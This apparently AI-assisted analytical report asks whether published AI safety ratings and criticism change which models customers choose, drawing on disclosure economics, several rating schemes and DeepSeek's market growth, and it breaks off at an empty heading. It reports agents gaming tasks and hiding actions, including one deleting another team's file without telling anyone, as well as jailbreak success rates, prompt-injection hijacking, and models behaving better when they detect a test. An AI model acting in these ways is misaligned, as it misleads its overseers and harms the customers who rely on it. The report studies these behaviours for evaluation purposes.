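# Whether published safety ratings change which AI systems customers choose

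## What is a safety rating, and how could one change what people buy?

A safety rating is a published grade, score or rank of how safe a product or its maker is, given by someone other than the seller. Examples include crash-test stars for cars and hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Several organisations now rate the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) models or the companies that develop them. Regulators, journalists and investors can all use these ratings. A common hope is that customers will also use them to move to safer products, and that sellers will then have to compete on safety.

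Quality ratings are much older than AI. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848 (Dranove and Jin, 2010), John Moody began rating bonds in 1909, and the magazine that became *Consumer Reports* first appeared in 1936. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by the economists Dranove and Jin, defines quality disclosure as systematic measurement and reporting for a sizeable share of the products in a market. This excludes most advertising, which contains little that a buyer could verify, and word of mouth, which nobody scores to a common standard.

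A rating can influence buyers even if it is inaccurate. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Dranove and Jin report Edelman's finding that websites certified by TRUSTe, an online trust authority, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites, apparently because TRUSTe did little checking.

### What buyers can check for themselves

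How much a buyer needs a rating depends on what the buyer can find out alone. Economists classify goods, or their individual attributes, by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and colleagues) gives clothes as an example of something a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which have attributes the buyer cannot judge even after use. After a repair, for example, a car's owner can tell that it runs but not whether it needed the new part.

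Most products have qualities of more than one type. A driver can see a car's colour in the showroom and learn within a week whether the seats are comfortable, but most drivers never find out how well the car protects them in a severe crash. Safety is often hard to judge from use because serious harm is rare. Suppose one product injures one user in a thousand each year and a rival injures one in ten thousand. Nearly all users of either product will go the year without injury, so they will learn almost nothing from experience about which is safer.

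A subscriber can check a chatbot's price before buying and judge within days how well it writes. But alignment is close to a pure credence attribute, one that buyers can't judge even after using the product. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking it. The subscriber sees the system's answers but can't see how it would act in other conditions.

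### Unseen quality and silent sellers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses a model of used cars to show that a market can close altogether when buyers cannot see quality. In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average three quarters of that price to buyers, so no trade takes place.

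Akerlof names guarantees, brands and licensing among the partial remedies that markets have found. A brand works because disappointed customers can stop buying it. They first have to notice the problem, so brands protect buyers much better on experience attributes than on credence attributes.

Sellers of good products could also prove their quality themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that even a monopolist with a poor product would disclose its quality, provided that lying is impossible and proof costs nothing. His example is a closed box that might hold anything up to 100 apples. If the seller states that it holds at least six, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since with seven the seller would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.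 Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them. He does best to withhold nothing, because buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the best seller discloses first, the next best then has to, and so on until only the worst are silent.

In practice, sellers often don't disclose their quality. The argument that they will holds only if buyers assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing, quality runs along one scale, and every buyer wants more of it. Dranove and Jin collect cases where the argument failed. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off their packaging. Mathios found that fat content varied widely among the brands that left it off, and that the fattiest lost significant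 sales once they had to print it, so shoppers had not been assuming the worst. Only about half of US health maintenance organisations (a type of health insurer) volunteered their quality scores, and some had their quality measured and then asked the assessor not to publish the results.

Milgrom's paper also covers a case closer to ordinary marketing, in which the buyer can take in only a few facts and the seller picks the most flattering ones. An outside rater removes that choice by fixing the measures in advance and applying them to every seller, as long as the rater can get the data without the seller's consent.

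### The chain from a rating to a purchase

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies and described a cycle in which buyers take in the information and change what they do, and sellers notice and change in response. They argue that buyers use new information when it serves a goal they already have, fits the way they already decide, and is easy to understand. For a safety rating, this means five conditions must all hold before it can change a purchase.

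The buyer has to see the rating while choosing. Los Angeles puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, where diners can easily read them, but few diners would look up the same grades in a database. Attention affects how even investors respond to information. Dranove and Jin cite a finding that when companies announced earnings late on a Friday, the immediate response in share prices was 15% weaker, and the delayed response 70% stronger, than when they announced on other weekdays.

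Then the buyer has to understand the rating. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, and one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Simple summaries do better. When General Motors gave its employees ratings of health plans, the employees responded to the overall index and not to the specific measures beneath it.

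Buyers must also care enough about safety to give up something else for it, such as a lower price. They are less likely to do so when the harm falls on other people. Evidence from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, suggests that even a personal stake may not be enough. Published plan ratings affected enrolment through the customer satisfaction scores, while more objective measures of quality had no effect. Dranove and Jin interpret this as a sign that people rely on the measures they find easiest to understand. If so, buyers are less likely to respond to technical safety scores.

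Even attentive and worried buyers will change their choice only if a rating shows them a difference between the options. Ratings of rare events tend to show little clear difference. An American government comparison of hospital death rates, for example, could identify only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest. The rating also has to tell buyers something new, since a grade that confirms what they already believed gives them no reason to switch.

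Finally, buyers need an acceptable alternative. A poor hygiene grade has little effect in a town with one restaurant, though it may persuade some people to eat at home. Workers who did understand the chemical data sheets often could not easily change jobs or persuade their managers to use other chemicals.

These losses compound, so if 63% of buyers meet each of the five conditions, independently of the others, only about one in ten meets all five. The real share can be even lower. Jin and Sorensen, in a study that Dranove and Jin describe, estimated that published ratings led 0.7% of retired US federal employees and other annuitants to change their choice of health plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to those who changed, or $1.11 averaged over everyone. So few changed mainly because most people stay in the plan they have.

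### When sellers move instead

A rating can change what buyers choose, which is called the demand response, and what sellers make or do, which is called the supply response. The supply response can be large even when the demand response is small. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 1998. Dranove and Jin attribute the fall more to restaurants becoming cleaner and people taking more care when cooking at home than to diners switching to cleaner restaurants. In Massachusetts, larger water utilities that had to mail contaminant reports to their customers cut their violations by 30–44%, even though households can rarely switch water companies.

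Sellers sometimes change their behavior before a disclosure affects their sales. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions when disclosure became compulsory, before the public or the press had reacted. Preparing a disclosure can also change how a company behaves. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes interviews with mutual fund professionals, who reported that having to draft and update accurate statements brings in lawyers and internal routines that shape how a fund is run, whether or not small investors read the statements.

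Sellers can also respond to a rating by neglecting what it doesn't measure. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, Lu found no significant improvement on the published measures and a decline on the unpublished ones. Homes had shifted effort towards the published measures. An AI safety rating that covered only some hazards would give developers the same incentive.

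### A worked example

A standard tool for studying demand, the logit model, makes the arithmetic of attention visible. It gives each product a utility, a single number that combines everything buyers like and dislike about it, price included. Individual tastes vary at random around that number, so the better product gets more of the market without getting all of it. With two products, the share of B is

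share of B = e^(utility of B) / (e^(utility of A) + e^(utility of B)),

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose product A has a utility of 1.0 and product B, which is safer but perhaps slower or more expensive, has a utility of 0.6. Without a rating, B's share is 1.822 / (2.718 + 1.822), or 40.1%. A good safety rating then adds 0.5 to B's utility for buyers who notice it. Among those buyers, B's utility rises to 1.1 and its share to 52.5%, enough to overtake A. But if only one buyer in ten notices the rating, B's overall share rises only to 41.4% (nine tenths of 40.1% plus one tenth of 52.5%), a change that would barely show in sales figures.

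The model also converts utility into dollars. If each extra dollar of monthly price lowers a product's utility by 0.05, then a rating that raises utility by 0.5 is worth $10 a month. That amount is the buyer's willingness to pay, the most he or she would pay for the rating.

Suppose every buyer notices the rating but values it at only 0.05. B's share is then 41.3%, almost the same as when one buyer in ten noticed the rating and cared a great deal about it. Sales data alone cannot distinguish these cases, but they call for different remedies. Putting the rating on the order page could change sales substantially if most buyers had not noticed it, but would do nothing if everyone had already seen it and cared little.

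### Telling a rating's effect from a coincidence

Sales in real markets are also subject to confounders, which are other changes that happen at the same time as the rating and could explain the change in sales. For example, a product may earn a better grade in the same month that its maker cuts the price or releases a new version. Good products also tend to sell well before anyone rates them. Studies of health-plan ratings that looked at earlier choices found that people already had some idea which plans were better, so a top-rated plan's large market share is weak evidence that the rating influenced their choices.

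Researchers can estimate a rating's effect by using a comparison group. They take the change in sales where buyers got the rating and subtract the change over the same period in a similar market where buyers did not. The estimate is less reliable when the two markets differ in other ways, and least reliable when sellers choose whether to seek a rating. Xiao found that child-care centres with voluntary accreditation tended to be worse in ways that parents could see and researchers could not, so simply comparing accredited and unaccredited centres would have understated how much parents valued accreditation.

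Sharp grade cut-offs offer a cleaner test. If 90 points earn an A, products with 89 and 90 points are nearly identical apart from the letter, so the letter probably caused any jump in sales between them. Pope used a related idea to study the hospital rankings of *U.S. News & World Report* and found that changes in a hospital's rank affected where patients went, even after he allowed for the underlying score. However, this comparison reveals little about products far from the cut-off, and sellers who can influence their own scores may cluster just above it.

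In a field trial, the researcher randomly chooses which shops or customers see the rating, so who sees it is unrelated to anything else that is changing. These trials measure real purchases, but they need a cooperative seller and usually cover a short period.

Choice experiments do not need a seller. People choose repeatedly between products whose attributes and prices vary at random, and the researcher uses these choices to estimate utilities and willingness to pay. This is often the only method available for a product or rating that does not exist yet. Its weaknesses are that participants may not spend real money and that all of them are shown the rating each time they choose. In the worked example, a choice experiment would estimate the 52.5%, while the market figure would be 41.4%.

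## Which AI safety ratings are published, and what do they measure?

Some AI safety ratings grade a company's practices, such as how it tests models before release and whether employees can safely report problems. Others test how its models behave, by giving a model a set of requests or tasks and counting how often it does something harmful. Behaviour tests examine the product customers use, but they detect only the kinds of harm the rater tests for.

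### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest rating of companies. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It relies on donors, chiefly Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, so the companies do not pay for their grades.

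| Domain | Indicators | Example of what it covers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Models' scores on public safety tests | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
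| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave | B+ |

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each expert grades only the domains they know well, against a fixed standard, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

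Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.88 and 0.87. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) all got an F.

The letter grades are less reliable than they look, because the institute appears to round every score down to the nearest grade in its scorecard. Anthropic got a C+ after scoring 0.04 below a B-, and xAI got an F after scoring 0.05 below a D-. OpenAI scored 0.02 below a C+, and the institute's report gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

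Counting the six domains equally also favours companies that publish a lot. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Some buyers would not want either indicator in a safety score. The measured behaviour of models has little weight. Four of the nine indicators on current harms are benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions or tasks), which would make up about 7% of the overall grade if every indicator in that domain had equal weight.

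The index's biggest weakness is that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and struggles to tell poor practices from poor transparency. For example, it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the survey and have no published safety framework, and all three scored badly. In Grossman's model of the silent seller, buyers would be right to assume the worst about them. But a company may also say little because its home regulators expect less public documentation. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but the summary could not supply the evidence that companies had not released.

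SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks domain of the company index, so the two ratings are not fully independent. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) took a similar approach, with 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The 12 companies scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

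Scores like these measure what a company has promised, and companies can change their promises. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

Researchers at Stanford University first published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores developers on how much they disclose about such things as their training data and the computing power they use. A developer could score well by being candid about poor practices, so the index is only an indirect measure of safety.

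### Ratings of models

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December, with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose between AI models. The firm already compares models on ability, price and speed, and sells analysis to businesses.

The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects. Measuring refusals alone would give the top score to a model that refused everything. The firm averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93. The results come from four public tests and one of the firm's own, which checks whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks.

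Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, including child abuse, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It left deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy and bias for later versions. The index therefore covers little of alignment. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still mislead a paying customer.

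Sellers also helped decide what the index covers. Artificial Analysis chose the first set of harms with advice from industry partners, and it drew up the wider list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models. The partners' involvement probably did little damage in the first version, because nobody defends the harms it covers. Their interests will matter more when the firm covers contested subjects such as manipulation.

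The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without a safety filter. This makes sense for judging what a determined wrongdoer could do, since they would not install a filter. However, a business that buys an open-weight model from a hosting company with good filters may get a safer service than it would expect from the score.

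Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* went online on the same day and covers more kinds of behaviour. By early December the company had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The tracker is meant partly to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a particular model, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in developers' training data, but this makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat.

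The benchmark closest to alignment measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This behavior would harm the business that bought the agent, whereas a model that helps a stranger build a weapon mostly harms other people.

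Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The differences among the lowest rates are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%. A gap of two or three points gives a buyer little reason to choose one model over another, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

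Some of the tracker's other figures depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants tried to make 24 models break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model (1 − 0.997^15) and an 84% chance against the second (1 − 0.886^15). A buyer would get a very different impression of the second model from 84% than from 11%, though both figures are accurate.

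Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it rates. The company announcement *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors in May 2026 and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

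This conflict of interest is milder than that of the bond-rating agencies. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and releases the data for free. Its customers' models also don't always do well. The older Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated in 14.1% of runs. Still, the ranking would be easier to trust if a group without such ties got similar results.

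Tests of behaviour also have weaknesses that a change of ownership would not fix. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings. They called for better measures of probability and a clearer account of what benchmarks can't measure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that grades chat models, acknowledges similar limits. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses artificial single prompts and does not test longer conversations. A good grade means that a model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference group of easily available models, not that it is free of risk.

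Alignment is especially hard to test because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. A high rate of cheating is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a problem than a low rate is evidence that it doesn't.

### Ratings for families

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, rates AI products' risk to children and teenagers on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers as high risk. At that time it rated ChatGPT as moderate, Anthropic's Claude (which is for adults) as minimal, and Meta AI as unacceptable.

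Common Sense Media's ratings apply to a product as a young person would use it, including its age checks and parental controls, so they match a family's decision more closely than a test of the underlying model does. They provide little information about agents or about harm to people outside the family. Common Sense Media has a possible conflict of interest because it has partnered with OpenAI since 2024.

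### Where the ratings disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic lead both the company index and the cheating test, though in opposite order, and xAI does badly in both. Google's models vary so much that a single grade for the company is a poor guide to any one of them.

| Developer | Company index, Summer 2026 | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
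| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is larger than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. For a business that wants an agent to clean up its servers, which Google model it picks could matter more than which developer it picks.

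Two tests of behaviour can also give conflicting results. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A developer can evidently make a model resistant to such attacks without making it honest about its own work, or vice versa.

DeepSeek's results vary even more. The research group EuroSafeAI rates models on four dimensions, partly derived from the European Union's AI Act. In its *Research Output*, DeepSeek V3.2 gets a B with 73 points out of 100, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three fewer than GPT-5.5. xAI's Grok 4.20 gets a B with 71. Yet DeepSeek and xAI both have an F in the company index. The grades differ partly because the index mostly grades practices, but its experts also found that DeepSeek did much worse than most rivals on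 the benchmarks they consulted. DeepSeek's results therefore also depend on which benchmarks are used, and perhaps on which of its models is tested.

In the EuroSafeAI ranking, a B covers every score from 65 to 79, and the models in second to sixteenth place all have one. A buyer who looked only at the letter grades could not tell these fifteen models apart.

These ratings can disagree without any of them being wrong. A business with a specific task should give more weight to a test that resembles it. A company's practices are better evidence about models that outsiders haven't tested yet, and about risks that arise inside the company before a release. The disagreements are still a problem for buyers, because sellers can quote whichever rating flatters them. OpenAI could truthfully quote the cheating test, and Anthropic the company index. A single outside rater would leave sellers less freedom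 to choose flattering facts.

One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel had a related worry that companies are "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. If so, a customer who switches from the third-placed company to the first gains less protection from those risks than the ranking implies. On existential safety, the top three companies all scored between D and D+.

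### Whether buyers see the ratings

The subscription pages for ChatGPT and Claude show prices and features but none of these grades, so customers see the grades only if they look for them elsewhere. Artificial Analysis comes closest to showing people safety ratings while they choose a model, since software developers already use its site to compare models and its launch article plots safety against intelligence. Common Sense Media similarly reaches parents who look up apps before letting their children use them.

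Most people who know of the company index probably heard of it through the news. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of earlier editions in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and other outlets. A news story can reach millions of people, but few of them will be choosing a chatbot that day. The institute describes the index as accessible to general audiences, but much of it consists of recommendations to the companies, such as making their safety thresholds measurable. These recommendations are more likely to be useful to regulators and the companies than to a customer choosing an app.

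Ratings of companies also go out of date quickly. The Summer 2026 index uses evidence up to 3 June, while the five newest models in Gray Swan's tracker date from 10 to 18 November. Tests of models can be more current, but not every model has been given every test. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer can compare the two on only some hazards.

Many people don't choose which model they use. They use whatever their employer has bought, or a model inside another company's product, and may not know who made it. A rating can affect which model they use only if it influences the employer or the company that built the product. The two ratings most explicitly meant for these professional buyers, from Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan, were four days old on 5 December 2026, too new to measure any effect on sales.

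## What did users do when DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT drew public criticism?

Well before the newest safety ratings appeared, DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT each drew public criticism. Use of DeepSeek and Grok grew anyway, while some ChatGPT users left. In January 2025 researchers reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had failed every item in a safety test. A year later, people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to flood his social network X with sexualised images of women and minors. In late February 2026, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon prompted calls to boycott ChatGPT. Prices, features and publicity were also changing during these episodes, so the effect of the criticism can't be isolated.

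### DeepSeek's failed safety tests

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes it as about equal to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store.

On 31 January, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, which sells security software, published a test of R1's safeguards. They gave it 50 jailbreaks, prompts worded to get harmful answers from a model that should refuse. R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). Fifty prompts is a small sample, but a model that blocked 6% of such prompts on average would have only a 4.5% chance of failing all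 50 (0.94^50).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, got a similar result eight months later. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

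Hijacking endangers the customer, so even buyers who cared only about their own interests had a reason to consider CAISI's results. Some may have discounted them because the US government wants American models to outcompete foreign ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". However, Cisco's earlier test had produced broadly similar results.

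NIST also reports that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. This figure was published together with CAISI's safety findings, so it can't show how users reacted to them; all of those downloads happened before the public could read the findings. At most, the figure shows that DeepSeek kept growing after the Cisco test.

The growth in DeepSeek's downloads after the Cisco test doesn't show that the test had no effect, because downloads might have grown more without it. If they would have reached fifteen times their earlier level had nobody tested R1, then growth to eleven times would mean that the bad publicity reduced downloads by more than a quarter. Nobody knows how much they would have grown without the test, and R1 was so new in January that there was no settled trend to project forward.

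### What DeepSeek offered instead

R1 was far cheaper than its closest rival. AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Taboga gives R1's price as $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for o1-preview, which had done better in Cisco's test.

A developer who needed 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $219 for R1 or $6,000 for o1-preview. Choosing R1 shows only that the developer would not pay an extra $5,781 a month for o1-preview's advantages, including safety. A developer who valued the safety at $1,000 a month would have made the same choice as one who valued it at nothing.

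DeepSeek's price advantage was less clear by the time of CAISI's evaluation. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini and explains that DeepSeek's lower list prices did not account for retries and extra steps. Staying with DeepSeek after learning this would be better evidence that a developer was indifferent to safety. But many developers probably compared only list prices, and some needed a model they could download and modify, which GPT-5-mini did not allow.

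Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models to their being free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, also credits open weights and low prices for the worldwide spread of Chinese AI. Price mattered to ordinary chatbot users too. In a survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 92.7% of DeepSeek's users were on its free tier. When R1 came out, OpenAI offered o1 only to paying subscribers.

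Not every cheap, open-weight Chinese model was as popular as R1. NIST later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had more than twice as many as R1. Gpt-oss was one of the American models that did better in CAISI's safety tests, so some developers may have chosen it because it was safer as well as free, but OpenAI's fame would explain the downloads equally well.

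### Bans, and what hosting changed

Several governments restricted DeepSeek, mostly because of where its app sent users' data. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, a day before the Cisco result came out. Within about a week, Taiwan, Australia and Texas had barred DeepSeek from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the app because of concerns about data security and propaganda.

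These bans reduced use in the places they covered, but they are poor evidence of whether safety ratings change what customers choose. Most were about privacy and the Chinese government, which a jailbreak test does not measure. They also took the decision away from individual users, some of whom might have kept using the app.

Microsoft had been offering R1 to its cloud customers since January. R1 was an open-weight model, so other companies could host it too, and their customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that some open-weight models had more than 20 competing hosts.

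Using DeepSeek's model through an American or European host removed the privacy risk behind most of the bans, but the model's weak safeguards remained. Ticong notes that CAISI tested weights running on local machines, not DeepSeek's own service, so the weaknesses are in the model itself. A host can add filters, and developers can retrain the model. Huawei and Zhejiang University, for example, produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Two DeepSeek customers may therefore face quite different risks.

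### The growth of Chinese models since 2025

The best public data on how developers choose models come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed 100 trillion tokens of use. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

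Their growth sped up in 2026. Taboga's estimates compare the closed models of four American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) with all other models on OpenRouter, including open-weight models from any country.

| Week beginning | Four US developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
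| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

American companies took part in this shift. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 4.5% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week from early February 2026. By July the share was around 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models on the whole platform were Chinese in the week ending 22 November, including the top two, both from DeepSeek.

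These figures exaggerate how far customers have abandoned American models. Use of the four developers' closed models grew almost forty-fold between January 2025 and July 2026, but their share fell because the whole market grew faster. Cheap models are also used for jobs that consume huge numbers of tokens but bring in little revenue. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, notes that Anthropic's Claude models still accounted for the largest share of spending on most kinds of task in November. In coding, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending, while DeepSeek's most-used model accounted for 5.2%.

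Nagle and Yue (2025) also estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all paid-for AI model use, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups. Spending records from the payments company Ramp show a much smaller shift among ordinary American businesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI, and both shares were still growing.

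The companies that did switch tended to cite cost and fit. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and its technology chief said specialising an open model could give good results for less money. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga argues that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, which a downloaded model does not provide. These customers may be avoiding Chinese models for reasons close to safety, but their absence barely shows in OpenRouter's totals.

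The growth in 2026 is weak evidence of how users responded to the specific findings against R1. The DeepSeek models that led OpenRouter in November 2026 were versions of V4.1, while CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested R1 and V3.1. A developer could have accepted that evaluation in full and still thought, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't apply to the newer models.

### How quickly developers switch

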